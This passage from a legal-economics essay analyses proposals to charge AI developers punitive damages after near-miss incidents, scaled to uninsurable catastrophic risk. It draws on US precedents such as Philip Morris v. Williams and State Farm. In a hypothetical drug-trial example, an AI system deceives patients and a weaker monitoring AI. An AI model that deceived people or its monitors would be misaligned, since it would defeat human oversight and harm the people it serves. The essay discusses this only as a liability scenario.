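There is no such record for r, and nobody could ever compile one that included an extinction. If developers had launched 1,000 systems without a catastrophe, the usual statistical methods would suggest only that the average risk was below about 3 in 1,000. For extinction, N could then be as high as about $240 trillion per system, but it could also be $80 billion if the risk were one in a million, or $80 million if it were one in a billion. Lowering the upper limit on the risk to one in a million would take about three million launches without a catastrophe, all of systems with similar risks.

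So a court has to rely on tests of the system, expert judgment and theories about how a catastrophe might happen. Experts can interpret this evidence in very different ways, and the award changes in proportion. If one expert puts r at 1 in 1,000,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, the resulting awards differ by a factor of 100.

Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. In the AXRP interview, he argued that regulators also have to know what developers should do about the risk, whereas a court can leave that to the developer. These are reasons to prefer liability to regulation, but they do not make r as easy to estimate as p, so N/q still lacks the kind of evidence that can support H/p.

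Uncertainty about r also changes what developers spend money on. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* warns that developers might find powerful legal teams a safer investment than safety. In the example with an N of $1 billion, suppose an extra $100 million of lawyers and expert witnesses could persuade a jury to halve its estimate of r. The developer would hire them only after a near miss, so their expected cost is $20 million. They would save it $500 million in expected damages, as much as the access controls would save for $300 million. A company disputing p can hire experts too, but a count of leaks limits how far they can shift the estimate.

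### How much of the argument survives

The detection argument justifies moving the charge for an unlitigable catastrophe into smaller cases. The calculation is the same whether the injurer escapes payment because nobody finds it, because it is bankrupt, or because the courts are gone. If near-miss cases are possible and the developer can pay the awards, N/q makes it expect to pay for the whole risk.

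Whether this leads to the right precautions is less certain. Courts would have to recognize what each developer had done to change both r and q. If they couldn't, they could use a fixed award scaled by the elasticity, but only for precautions that prevent near misses and catastrophes together. In either case, the developer would have to believe that near misses were likely enough to worry about, and the court would need an estimate of r better than a guess.

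These conditions are most likely to hold for a rich developer whose systems pose a moderate risk and tend to fail in small, visible ways before they fail badly. They are least likely to hold for a very dangerous system that is good at waiting, because its near misses would be rare and the award for one would be far more than its developer could pay.

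## Which part of the risk the award should cover

Two juries could agree on the chance and cost of every catastrophe a system might cause and still reach very different values of N if they disagreed about which part of that harm to count. Dividing N by the near-miss probability, q, then widens the gap. If q is 10%, a one-dollar difference in N becomes a ten-dollar difference in the award.

### Where compensable harm ends

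Economists have usually wanted to leave potential harm out of punitive damages. *On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages*, a short theoretical note, calls this the received view, even though several studies have found that juries and courts do consider potential harm. The view makes sense if the injurer would pay for the larger harm whenever it happened, because charging for it in a smaller case would make the injurer pay twice.

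The note finds an exception when courts apply lower multipliers to larger harms. Insolvency has a similar but more extreme effect, since the injurer pays a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows.

Weil's proposal is consistent with this, since only harms too large for compensatory damages count toward N. The right threshold is less clear. Weil put it at $1 trillion in his paper, but in the AXRP interview he suggested starting low and letting developers raise it by proving that they could insure against more.

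Suppose a system could cause any of three catastrophes, each with an expected cost of $50 million. The threshold determines how many of them count:

| Size of the harm | Chance | $10 billion threshold | $100 billion threshold | $1 trillion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| $500 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $5 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
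| **N** | | $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |

If the threshold is higher than the developer can pay, some expected harm goes uncharged. With a threshold of $1 trillion, compensatory damages are supposed to cover the two smaller catastrophes. But a developer that can pay only $10 billion expects to pay $10 million for the first and $1 million for the second, which leaves $89 million of expected harm uncharged. If the threshold is lower than the developer can pay, the award charges for harms the developer would have paid for anyway.

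The right threshold is therefore A, which varies by developer. It makes sense to start with a low threshold because a developer knows more about its assets and insurance than the plaintiffs do, and a low threshold gives it a reason to disclose them. An insurance policy should raise the threshold only for the harms it covers.

The threshold matters most for disasters that would bankrupt a developer but leave society working, since extinction counts toward N wherever the threshold is set. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, whose failure could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They thought the maximum size of an insurable risk might become a central question for insurers and policymakers.

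The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill, uses a threshold for another purpose. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does at least $1 billion of property damage. At $10 million a life, 100 deaths also come to $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. Victims of such a disaster would not have to prove negligence, but the developer would pay only for harm that happens. It would therefore pay no more than A after a larger disaster, and nothing for the risk of one after a near miss.

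### The whole loss or the part that goes unpaid

A developer that goes bankrupt still pays part of the award, and N should leave that part out. Suppose a developer can pay $10 billion and its system creates two risks:

- a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $50 billion loss, after which the courts still work;
- a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss that ends the courts.

If N counts the whole of each loss, it is $5 million plus $10 million, or $15 million. But the developer would pay $10 billion of the smaller loss, leaving $40 billion unpaid. If N counts only the unpaid losses, it is $4 million plus $10 million, or $14 million.

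The $1 million difference is the developer's expected payment in bankruptcy, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion. If N included this $1 million, the developer would expect to pay $16 million for $15 million of expected harm. In general, a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer adds r × (C − A) to N if the courts would survive it and r × C if they would not.

Weil's examples count the whole loss. For the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's 2024 commentary, a developer that could pay $10 billion would leave $990 billion unpaid, so the simplification makes a difference of only 1%. The error is much larger for harms just above A. The next table gives the developer's total expected payment for a 1-in-1,000 risk, including both compensatory and punitive damages, if it can pay $10 billion and the courts survive:

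| Size of the harm | Expected harm | Expected payment if N counts the whole loss | Expected payment if N counts the unpaid part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| $11 billion | $11 million | $21 million | $11 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $110 million | $100 million |

When N includes the whole loss, the payment jumps at the threshold. Reducing the harm from $11 billion to $9 billion is worth $2 million to society but saves the developer $12 million.

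Counting only the unpaid part also gives the developer the right incentive to insure. Shavell's judgment-proof injurer avoids insurance because much of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Suppose the developer with $10 billion could insure the other $40 billion of the smaller loss for a fair premium of $4 million. Without a near-miss award, the policy would only add to its costs. If the award counts only the unpaid part, the policy reduces N by $4 million and the developer breaks even, so a cautious developer would buy it. If N counted the whole loss, the policy would reduce it by $5 million, and the developer would buy the policy even at a price well above the fair premium.

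The amount to subtract is what the victims would collect, even if shareholders would lose more. When a disaster destroys a business, the lost value is a further cost to society and doesn't compensate the victims.

Payments by other companies raise a harder problem. The plan for joint liability across the AI industry, which Lawfare also published, is modeled on the state associations that pay claims when an insurance company fails. The victims of the $50 billion loss might recover all of it, but $40 billion would come from the developer's rivals. The developer that took the risk would still expect to lose only $10 billion, so it would have no more incentive to be careful.

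The plan relies on companies monitoring each other to limit their shared exposure. If this monitoring led rivals to charge a risky developer more in advance, N should exclude the extra charge. Otherwise, on deterrence grounds, N should exclude only what the developer itself would pay.

### All of the risk or only the unreasonable part

Even a careful developer creates some risk. Under strict liability, N includes that risk, but under negligence a court could charge only for the risk that reasonable care would have removed.

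Take the drug-trial developer again, with its 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and suppose that a court regards the $300 million access controls, which halve that chance, as reasonable care. These are the amounts that a near-miss award would charge for in each case:

| Developer's choice | All of the risk | Only the unreasonable part |
|---|---|---|
| No access controls | $1 billion | $500 million |
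| Access controls | $500 million | $0 |

Under either rule, the controls save the developer $500 million, so it has the right incentive to buy them. Only the full charge also gives it a reason to look for better precautions afterward, or to cancel a system that is too dangerous even with the controls.

The full charge can also stop a launch that would benefit society. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because AI development benefits people who never pay the developer. Suppose the system with access controls would earn its developer $400 million after all other costs and give outsiders another $300 million in benefits. Its remaining risk costs $500 million, so society would gain $200 million from the launch. A developer that had to pay for all of the risk would lose $100 million, so it would cancel the launch.

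Weil would correct this with grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits outsiders. Excusing every developer from liability for part of its risk is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it gives the most to the developers with the most dangerous systems. If the same system did not benefit outsiders, charging the developer only for the unreasonable part of the risk would let it launch the system at a net loss to society of $100 million.

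#### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan's other argument for negligence concerns insolvency. In one of the article's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety regimes to reduce the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. These are the total costs of each choice, including the safety regime itself:

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
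|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability with no near-miss award, the developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes, because doing so could free it from all liability.

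The figures support this for the advanced regime. If a court accepts that regime as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for it and owes nothing after a catastrophe, which is less than the $60 million cost of the basic regime. But if the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy instead.

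A near-miss award can do better than either rule, provided the developer can afford it. Strict liability fails in this example because the developer loses only $5 billion in a $200 billion catastrophe. If near-miss awards made the developer pay for the other $195 billion in expectation, its costs would match society's and it would choose the comprehensive regime.

Ramakrishnan's argument applies again when the near-miss award is itself too large to collect. Suppose the developer with an N of $1 billion can pay $10 billion and has a 5% chance of a near-miss case. Leaving aside compensatory damages, under a full charge it owes $20 billion without the access controls and $10 billion with them. It pays $10 billion either way, so the controls save it nothing. If the court charges only for the unreasonable part of the risk, the developer owes $10 billion without the controls and nothing with them.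 The controls then save it an expected $500 million, so it buys them.

Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, found a similar advantage in a rule called proportional liability. This rule multiplies the harm by the probability that the injurer's negligence caused it. If the chance of a catastrophe is r and reasonable care would have reduced it to r*, that probability is (r − r*)/r. The expected damages are therefore

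r × C × (r − r*)/r = (r − r*) × C,

which is the unreasonable part of the risk. They showed that this rule does better than strict liability when injurers may be insolvent, as long as courts do not set the standard of care too low. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* also favors negligence: Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) compared it with punitive damages and other remedies for injurers that cannot pay in full. Neither result covers an award collected after a near miss, when the developer may still have plenty of money.

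A court that uses negligence should avoid charging for all of N as soon as a developer falls slightly short of reasonable care. Suppose reasonable care would bring the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe down to 5 in 100,000, and a developer brings it down to 5.1 in 100,000. Charging for all of the risk would cost the developer $510 million in expectation, compared with nothing if it had met the standard. Charging only for the unreasonable part would cost it $10 million, so a small mistake by the court about either probability would do little damage. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, likewise found their rule less vulnerable to court errors than other rules.

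The practical objection is that the court has to estimate two tiny probabilities, r and r*, and subtract one from the other. It also has to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that nobody fully understands. Weil thinks strict liability is easier to apply because it avoids that decision.

The two rules give the same result when a reasonable developer would not have launched the system at all, because reasonable care would then have removed all of the risk and the unreasonable part is the whole of N. Weil doubts that negligence law can apply to the decision to launch. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treated dangerous AI systems the same way, the choice between the rules would matter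 mainly when launching a system was reasonable but the developer took too few precautions.

### Risk before or after the near miss

Weil judges N as of training or deployment, without hindsight. Hindsight could make N much larger if the system proved dangerous, or zero if the developer withdrew it.

Suppose that, at launch, a careful developer would have seen a 10% chance that its system was deceptive. A deceptive system has a 50% chance of leading to a near-miss case and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, while an honest system causes neither. At launch, then, q is 5% and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. After a near miss, everyone knows that the system was deceptive. If the court keeps q at 5%, these are the awards:

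| When the court judges the risk | Chance of catastrophe | N | Award | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| After the near miss, ignoring the withdrawal | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| After the near miss and the withdrawal | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the first award makes the developer expect to pay for the risk it took. The second charges ten times too much because it combines the chance of catastrophe estimated after the near miss with the probability of a near miss estimated before it. If the court used the later estimates for both, it would divide $10 billion by 50% and get $20 billion again. The chance that the system was deceptive affects N and q equally, so it cancels out.

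In this example, the award would be the same whether the chance of deception at launch was 10% or 30%, so the two sides would not need to settle that dispute. The chance cancels out because near misses and catastrophes come from the same flaw. If honest systems also hurt patients through dosing errors, it would no longer cancel out.

The details of the failure can still matter. In the version of the drug trial in Weil's 2024 commentary, the system also deceives a weaker but more trusted AI system that was monitoring it. If proper tests would have revealed this ability before launch, the jury should take it into account, and an estimated 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe may be too low. If no reasonable test would have revealed it, Weil's rule excludes it from the jury's estimate.

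Judging the risk by what the developer knew can discourage it from finding out more. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability already gives companies a reason not to investigate dangers, since the results may help plaintiffs. He thinks strict liability makes this worse. Weil's rule partly addresses the problem by including what the developer should have known, but a court would still have to decide what a test the developer never ran would have found.

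### One route to catastrophe or all of them

A near miss usually reveals only one way that a system could cause a catastrophe. The drug trial reveals deception, for example, but the same system might also help a terrorist build a biological weapon. The court could base the award on both risks or only on the one that the drug trial revealed.

Weil would charge for both, because N in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* covers every route evaluators can identify.

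Suppose deception accounts for $600 million of N and misuse for $400 million. The system has a 20% chance of a near miss involving deception and a 10% chance of one involving misuse, so the expected number of cases is 0.3. A court could calculate the awards in three ways:

| What each case charges for | Award after deception | Award after misuse | Developer's total expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
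| Its own route, divided by the chance of that kind of case | $3 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Both routes, divided by the chance of that kind of case | $5 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Both routes, divided by the expected number of cases | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $1 billion |

The trial stays closer to the evidence if the award covers only the route to catastrophe involved in that case. A jury that hears from deceived patients can concentrate on deception, and experts need not argue about biological weapons. If each award covers both routes, the developer pays twice for the same risk when the court forgets that the other kind of case may also arise.

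The narrower charge fails if one route never leads to a near miss. If every attempt to misuse the system either fails harmlessly or causes a catastrophe, no case arises in which a court could charge the developer the $400 million for misuse. The court could instead include it in the deception cases, raising each award from $3 billion to $5 billion. If the court also recomputed N, a safeguard that halved the risk of misuse would save the developer $200 million, even though it would not prevent any lawsuits. The court would cover all of the risk without counting any of it twice if it charged for each route in that route's own cases and added the routes that never lead to near misses to whatever cases are available.

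### Risk the developer has already paid for

If a system harms people more than once, the defendant may pay twice for the same risk, depending on how the court calculated the first award. Suppose N is $1 billion, and there is a 10% chance of exactly one near-miss case and a 5% chance of two. The chance of at least one case is 15%, but the expected number of cases is 0.2.

Courts could charge about $6.7 billion in the first case and nothing in the second, or $5 billion in every case. Either way, the developer expects to pay $1 billion. If courts charged $6.7 billion in every case, it would expect to pay about $1.3 billion. If they set the award at $5 billion but credited it in full in the second case, so that the developer owed nothing there, it would expect to pay only $750 million.

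Weil would assess the risks of a modified version of the system separately. This avoids charging twice for the same risk as long as the new N includes only the risk from launching the new version.

Patients harmed in the same near miss may also sue in different states. Weil's formula gives each plaintiff a share of a single sum. If two courts each hear cases covering half of the harm and the total award should be $5 billion, each court awards $2.5 billion.

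But the courts may disagree about N. Suppose the first estimates N at $1 billion and the second at $3 billion, and q is 20%. If each awards only its share, the first awards $2.5 billion and the second $7.5 billion. The total of $10 billion is what a single court would award if it estimated N at $2 billion, the average of the two estimates.

Credits work less well here. If the first court awarded the full $5 billion, the second would calculate a total of $15 billion and order the developer to pay the remaining $10 billion. If the courts ruled in the opposite order, the developer would pay $15 billion in the first case and nothing in the second. Either way, the developer pays the highest estimate any court reaches, which is too much if the courts are equally likely to guess too high or too low.

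One company may build a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it. In the AXRP interview, Weil explained that patients might be able to sue all three but could never collect more than their full damages. The same limit should apply to the catastrophic risk, because charging each company for all of N would collect N three times.

Credit for an advance fee requires more care. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a fee for each training run, set according to the uninsurable risk. If the fee covered all of that risk, there would be nothing left for a near-miss award to collect. If it covered only part, the court should subtract the fee from N before dividing by q:

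award = (N − fee)/q.

Suppose N is $1 billion, q is 20% and the developer has paid a fee of $400 million. The correct award is the remaining $600 million divided by 20%, or $3 billion. The developer then expects to pay $600 million in punitive damages on top of the fee, for a total of $1 billion. If the court instead divided the full $1 billion by 20% and then subtracted the fee, the award would be $4.6 billion and the expected total would be $1.32 billion. The developer pays the fee for certain but pays the award only one time in five, so each dollar of the fee should take five dollars off the award.

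### Harm that no other payment reaches

Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning about injurers who escape liability, applied to catastrophes, implies that N should be the expected harm that the developer's other payments would not cover. N excludes harm the developer could pay for, whatever victims could collect in bankruptcy, and any risk the developer has already paid for. It includes harm from routes to catastrophe that never lead to a near miss of their own. It is calculated from the probabilities at launch because the developer acted on those.

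The detection argument starts from whatever liability rule is in place, so it gives no reason to choose between charging for all of the risk and charging only for the unreasonable part. Under strict liability, even a careful developer owes damages that it escapes when harm goes undetected, while under negligence a careful developer owes nothing.

However, it bases the award on the harm itself, which may be larger than the damages courts allow. In the AXRP interview, Weil pointed out that in almost every American state, no one can recover the value of a dead person's life to that person. Relatives can sue for their own losses, but extinction would leave no relatives. If N were set to the compensatory damages available under current law, a quick and painless extinction would add nothing to N. Weil thought courts were unlikely to take the rule that far, but wanted legislatures to change it.

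For the developer that can pay $10 billion and could cause a $50 billion or a $10 trillion loss, N is $14 million under strict liability. If it has paid a $2 million fee in advance and has a 10% chance of a near-miss case, the award is the remaining $12 million divided by 10%, or $120 million. It expects to pay $12 million in punitive damages, $2 million for the fee and $1 million in compensatory damages after the smaller catastrophe. The total is $15 million, which equals the expected harm from both catastrophes.

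## Whether courts may charge for absent victims or for harm that never happened

An award that gives an injurer the right incentive may still be unlawful. In the United States, state law determines whether a plaintiff can get punitive damages. The Constitution's Due Process Clause, which protects people from arbitrary loss of property, limits how large the award can be and what a jury can base it on. These rules affect the two multipliers differently because the detection multiplier charges for harm to people who are not in court, while the catastrophe-based award charges for harm nobody has suffered.

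### Victims who never sued

Jesse Williams smoked Marlboros for most of his life and died of lung cancer. His widow, Mayola, sued Philip Morris in Oregon, and her lawyer urged the jury to punish the company for harming thousands of other smokers in the state as well. The jury awarded about $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages.

In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court overturned the punitive award by five votes to four, holding that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams* (Colby, 2008) explains that American courts had until then routinely let juries punish a company for all the harm it did to society.

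The Court's main concern was that a company can't defend itself against people who aren't there. Philip Morris might have shown that a particular smoker knew cigarettes were dangerous, but only if that smoker's claim was before the jury. (Mayola Williams kept her award in the end, because Oregon's highest court upheld it again in 2008 on a separate point of state law.)

The ruling in *Williams* is a problem for the usual explanation of the detection multiplier. When the plant with the leaking tank pays $4 million for a $1 million leak, the extra $3 million accounts for three other leaks that nobody traced. The victims of those leaks are not parties to the case, so a jury that added the money to punish the plant for harming them would violate the ruling.

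The same $4 million can also be seen as a charge for these plaintiffs' injuries alone. The multiplier depends on how likely the plant was, when it chose its tank, to have to pay for a leak, and it applies even to a plant that has leaked only once. On this view, the extra money reflects the odds that these plaintiffs would never have found the source of their illness.

The Supreme Court had already been skeptical of a similar argument in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against Curtis Campbell, a driver it insured, after a fatal car accident, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. A Utah jury awarded Campbell and his wife $145 million in punitive damages, plus compensatory damages that were later reduced to $1 million. Utah's highest court justified the punitive award partly by reasoning that State Farm hid its conduct so well that it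 would be punished in at most one case in 50,000.

With a p of 1 in 50,000, H/p would have been $50 billion, far more than the $145 million award. The Supreme Court still found the award excessive and said the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. In *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman* (2001), the Court had said Polinsky and Shavell's approach might be attractive policy but doubted that juries normally made such calculations.

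*Williams* lets juries consider harm to strangers only in deciding how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, which then affects the award. Hubbard (2008), in *Substantive Due Process Limits on Punitive Damages Awards*, thought this distinction was close to meaningless. If a jury adds money because harm to other people made the conduct worse, the extra money seems to be for that harm.

The distinction matters for catastrophes because the Court applied it to risk, saying that conduct that endangers many people is likely to be more reprehensible than conduct that endangers a few. So a jury could treat the drug-trial developer more harshly for having put everyone in danger, but it could not calculate N, divide it by q, and award the result as punishment.

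### Harm that might have happened

The best precedent for a catastrophe-based award comes from a dispute over oil and gas. TXO had agreed to pay royalties to Alliance Resources for drilling rights in West Virginia. Hoping to pay less, TXO then acquired a worthless deed to the same rights and sued, claiming that Alliance's title was in doubt. Alliance countersued for slander of title, which means making false claims about who owns a property.

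In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times Alliance's actual loss. The jury had also awarded Alliance that loss, the $19,000 it had spent defending its title. The lead opinion, by three justices, compared the $10 million with what Alliance would have lost if TXO's scheme had worked. Estimates of that loss ran from $1 million to $8.3 million, so the punitive damages were between 1.2 and 10 times the potential harm.

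The opinion also repeated an example from a West Virginia court, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably award $10 in compensatory damages and thousands in punitive damages. This is a near miss in much the same sense as Weil's drug trial, because the harm before the court is small but the conduct could easily have killed someone.

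Later cases kept the idea but narrowed it. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a majority of the Court included potential harm in its test for excessive awards. As Hubbard summarizes it, the test has three parts:

- how reprehensible the conduct was;
- the ratio of the punitive award to the actual and potential harm;
- the criminal or regulatory penalties for comparable conduct.

In *Cooper*, the Court did not accept the plaintiff's estimate of potential harm. A toolmaker had won $50,000 in compensatory damages and $4.5 million in punitive damages from a rival that used a photograph of its tool in advertisements. The toolmaker estimated the potential harm at about $3 million, based on the profits the rival expected to make. The Court thought it unrealistic to attribute all of the rival's sales to the photograph, and a lower court later cut the punitive damages to $500,000.

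The most important change came in *Williams*, where the Court said that the potential harm in its earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff. The lead opinion in *TXO* had also mentioned possible harm to other victims if similar conduct went undeterred.

### Whose harm a catastrophe would be

An extinction would have killed the patients injured in the drug trial along with everyone else, so a very small part of the catastrophe is potential harm to the plaintiffs. The 400 patients are one 20-millionth of the world's population. If N is $80 billion, their share is $4,000.

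The rest is potential harm to strangers, and neither case covers that exactly. *Williams* concerned people who had been injured but were not in court, while *TXO* concerned a loss that its intended victim had escaped. A plaintiff's lawyer could argue that *Williams* does not apply, since nobody outside the case has an injury for which the jury could punish the developer. The lawyer could add that the developer loses no defense, because it could not plausibly claim that eight billion people knew about the risk and accepted it.

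But the Court in *Williams* also did not want juries guessing how many other victims there were and how badly they were hurt. A jury estimating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would have even less to go on. This concern, together with the Court's remark about potential harm to the plaintiff, suggests that judges would treat nearly all of N as harm to strangers, at least if the award was meant as punishment. The Supreme Court has not decided such a case.

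It is also unclear how courts should count an unlikely harm. *TXO* counted the whole loss that Alliance would have suffered, with no reduction for the chance that the scheme would fail. At $10 million a life, the potential loss to the 400 patients is $4 billion, or the $4,000 already mentioned once it is multiplied by the chance of extinction. But the defendant in *TXO* had tried to cause the loss, and *Gore* referred to harm likely to result. A one-in-a-million accident is neither intended nor likely, so a court may well ignore it.

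### The single-digit ratio

*State Farm* also said that few awards would satisfy due process if the punitive damages were ten or more times the compensatory damages. Where compensatory damages are substantial, the limit might be as low as one to one.

Under the detection multiplier, the punitive damages are H(1 − p)/p, so their ratio to the compensatory damages is (1 − p)/p. The ratio is nine or less when p is at least 10%. A nine-to-one limit therefore allows the full multiplier in many ordinary cases.

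For the catastrophe-based award, the corresponding condition is that N/q can be no more than nine times the compensatory damages in the near-miss case. Multiplying both sides by q gives

N ≤ 9 × expected compensatory damages.

In other words, the award can cover the whole catastrophic risk only if that risk costs no more than nine times as much as the near misses are expected to cost. Weil is most concerned about systems for which the catastrophe is by far the larger part of the expected harm. These are the figures for some of the earlier examples:

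| Example | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages needed | Ratio | Most that nine to one allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant that pays for one leak in four | $1 million | $3 million | 3 | $9 million |
| Drug trial, N of $1 billion and q of 20% | $50 million | $5 billion | 100 | $450 million |
| Drug trial, N of $80 billion and a certain near miss | $400 million | $80 billion | 200 | $3.6 billion |

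In the example with an N of $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay 20% of $450 million, or $90 million, which is 9% of N. The limit would also distort even a rich developer's spending on safety, as an inability to pay does. The developer would owe $450 million with or without the access controls, so installing them would save it nothing, but the message filter would save it $45 million in expected punitive damages.

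The Court allows exceptions to the single-digit rule. A higher ratio may be acceptable when an especially bad act causes only a small economic loss, when the injury is hard to detect, or when harm such as distress is hard to value. According to Klass's *Punitive Damages and Valuing Harm*, lower courts have been willing to exceed single digits when compensatory damages are small, but have had more difficulty when the harm is hard to value.

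The exception for injuries that are hard to detect is close to the economists' reasoning, and the guests with bedbugs kept an award about 37 times their compensatory damages. The drug trial is much harder to fit into any of these exceptions. The patients' injuries are large, obvious and about as easy to value as any other medical harm. The catastrophe is hard to value, but the exceptions concern harm that has happened.

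Klass proposes that courts look for uncompensated harm, such as damage to a river that no plaintiff owns, and count it when setting punitive damages, even when it exceeds the compensatory award. Much of the money would go to public or nonprofit bodies so that plaintiffs would not get a windfall. This would help in a pollution case, but after a near miss, the larger harm never occurred, so there is no loss from it to compensate.

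Weil's similar idea of sending part of the award to an AI safety fund could create a further constitutional problem. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, but as Hubbard notes, the Supreme Court held in 1989 that this ban does not apply to punitive damages when the government neither brings the case nor has a right to a share of the money. If the government owned the fund, a developer could argue that the award was a fine.

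### The need for malice or recklessness

Weil (2024) lists the usual requirement of malice or recklessness among the "formidable barriers" to the proposal, because plaintiffs are unlikely to prove either in most cases of AI harm. The requirement also keeps courts from applying the detection multiplier to injurers who were merely careless or strictly liable.

A developer that knowingly ran a large risk might still count as reckless, and its own warnings could be used against it. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately planned for the political backlash after a catastrophic incident. Such evidence might help show that a company knew of the danger. But a rule that charges only developers who know about a risk gives developers another reason not to look for risks, the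 problem Ramakrishnan raised about liability more generally.

The malice requirement is easier to overcome than the constitutional limits because it comes from state law. Weil argues that state courts could drop it for uninsurable risks under their ordinary power to develop the common law, and that state legislatures or Congress could do so by statute.

Some states have much stricter rules. Krauss (2010), in *“Retributive Damages” and the Death of Private Ordering*, counted four states whose highest courts did not allow punitive damages under the common law and a fifth that had abolished them by statute, except where a statute specifically allows them. Many other states had caps, including Virginia, where the limit was $350,000, a tiny fraction of an award in the billions.

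### Punishment or price

Krauss also objects in principle to using tort law in this way. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has done something wrong and may have committed a crime, but owes nothing in tort, because tort law exists to put right the harm that one person does to another. By the same reasoning, a drunk driver who only scratches a parked car should pay for the scratch, not for injuries to pedestrians who might have been there. A developer whose system injured 400 patients should pay those patients for their injuries.

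The law punishes people for creating some risks even when no harm results. Attempted murder is a crime, and so is reckless endangerment in many places. But criminal defendants have protections that a company in a tort case does not. The state has to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, cannot try someone twice for the same offense, and cannot apply a new criminal law to past conduct. In a tort case, the plaintiff can make the company hand over its internal documents and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

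Colby builds a theory of punitive damages on this difference. Historically, he argues, punitive damages punished the wrong done to one person and served as a legal substitute for private revenge. A court that uses them to punish a wrong against the public is doing what criminal law does, but without its safeguards. Endangering everyone on Earth is clearly a public wrong, so the catastrophe-based award, if justified as punishment, would fail Colby's test completely.

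The economists reply that the award is a price. The developer owes it for the expected cost of the risk, whether or not anyone at the company deserves blame, just as a driver pays an insurance premium without having done anything wrong. Colby accepts this for the detection multiplier. He argues that *Williams* forbids extra damages only when they punish public wrongs, and that states may still create a separate category of damages to make defendants bear the costs of their conduct.

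Treating the award as a price answers one complaint about fairness. Suppose two developers each launch a system with an N of $1 billion and a q of 20%, and only one has a near miss. That developer pays $5 billion and the other pays nothing, although they behaved identically. This difference would be arbitrary as a punishment, but it is less troubling as a price because each developer faced an expected payment of $1 billion when it decided to launch.

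That doesn't fully answer Krauss's objection. He would leave public policy to public law, and a charge for endangering the whole world is public policy whatever it is called. Someone who accepts that the developer should pay for the risk can still ask why it should pay in a lawsuit that a few hundred patients filed over something else.

Calling the award a price might not satisfy the Supreme Court either. The Court gave little weight to the deterrence argument in *State Farm*, and Colby described his own view as contrary to the emerging conventional wisdom. The Due Process Clause also protects a defendant's property from arbitrary loss, so a jury's guess about r could be a problem even if nobody calls the award punitive. And the award is a punishment, whatever it is called, if the jury can raise it because the developer is rich or because its emails were appalling.

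### What a statute could change

Weil would rather see legislatures than judges adopt the scheme. After listing the obstacles in existing doctrine, he wrote that his case for liability "should not be mistaken for an argument for judge-made law." In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he called his proposals controversial and said that most objections came from people who doubted either the catastrophic risk or the politics. Ramakrishnan cites a version of Weil's paper due out in 2027 that still has punitive damages in its title.

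A legislature could remove the malice requirement and any state cap. The Due Process Clause would still apply, but the legislature could make the award easier to defend. It could follow Colby and define the award as a charge for risk, with a formula that limits the jury's discretion. It could also set a civil penalty for launching a system with a comparable risk, which would help under the third part of the *Gore* test.

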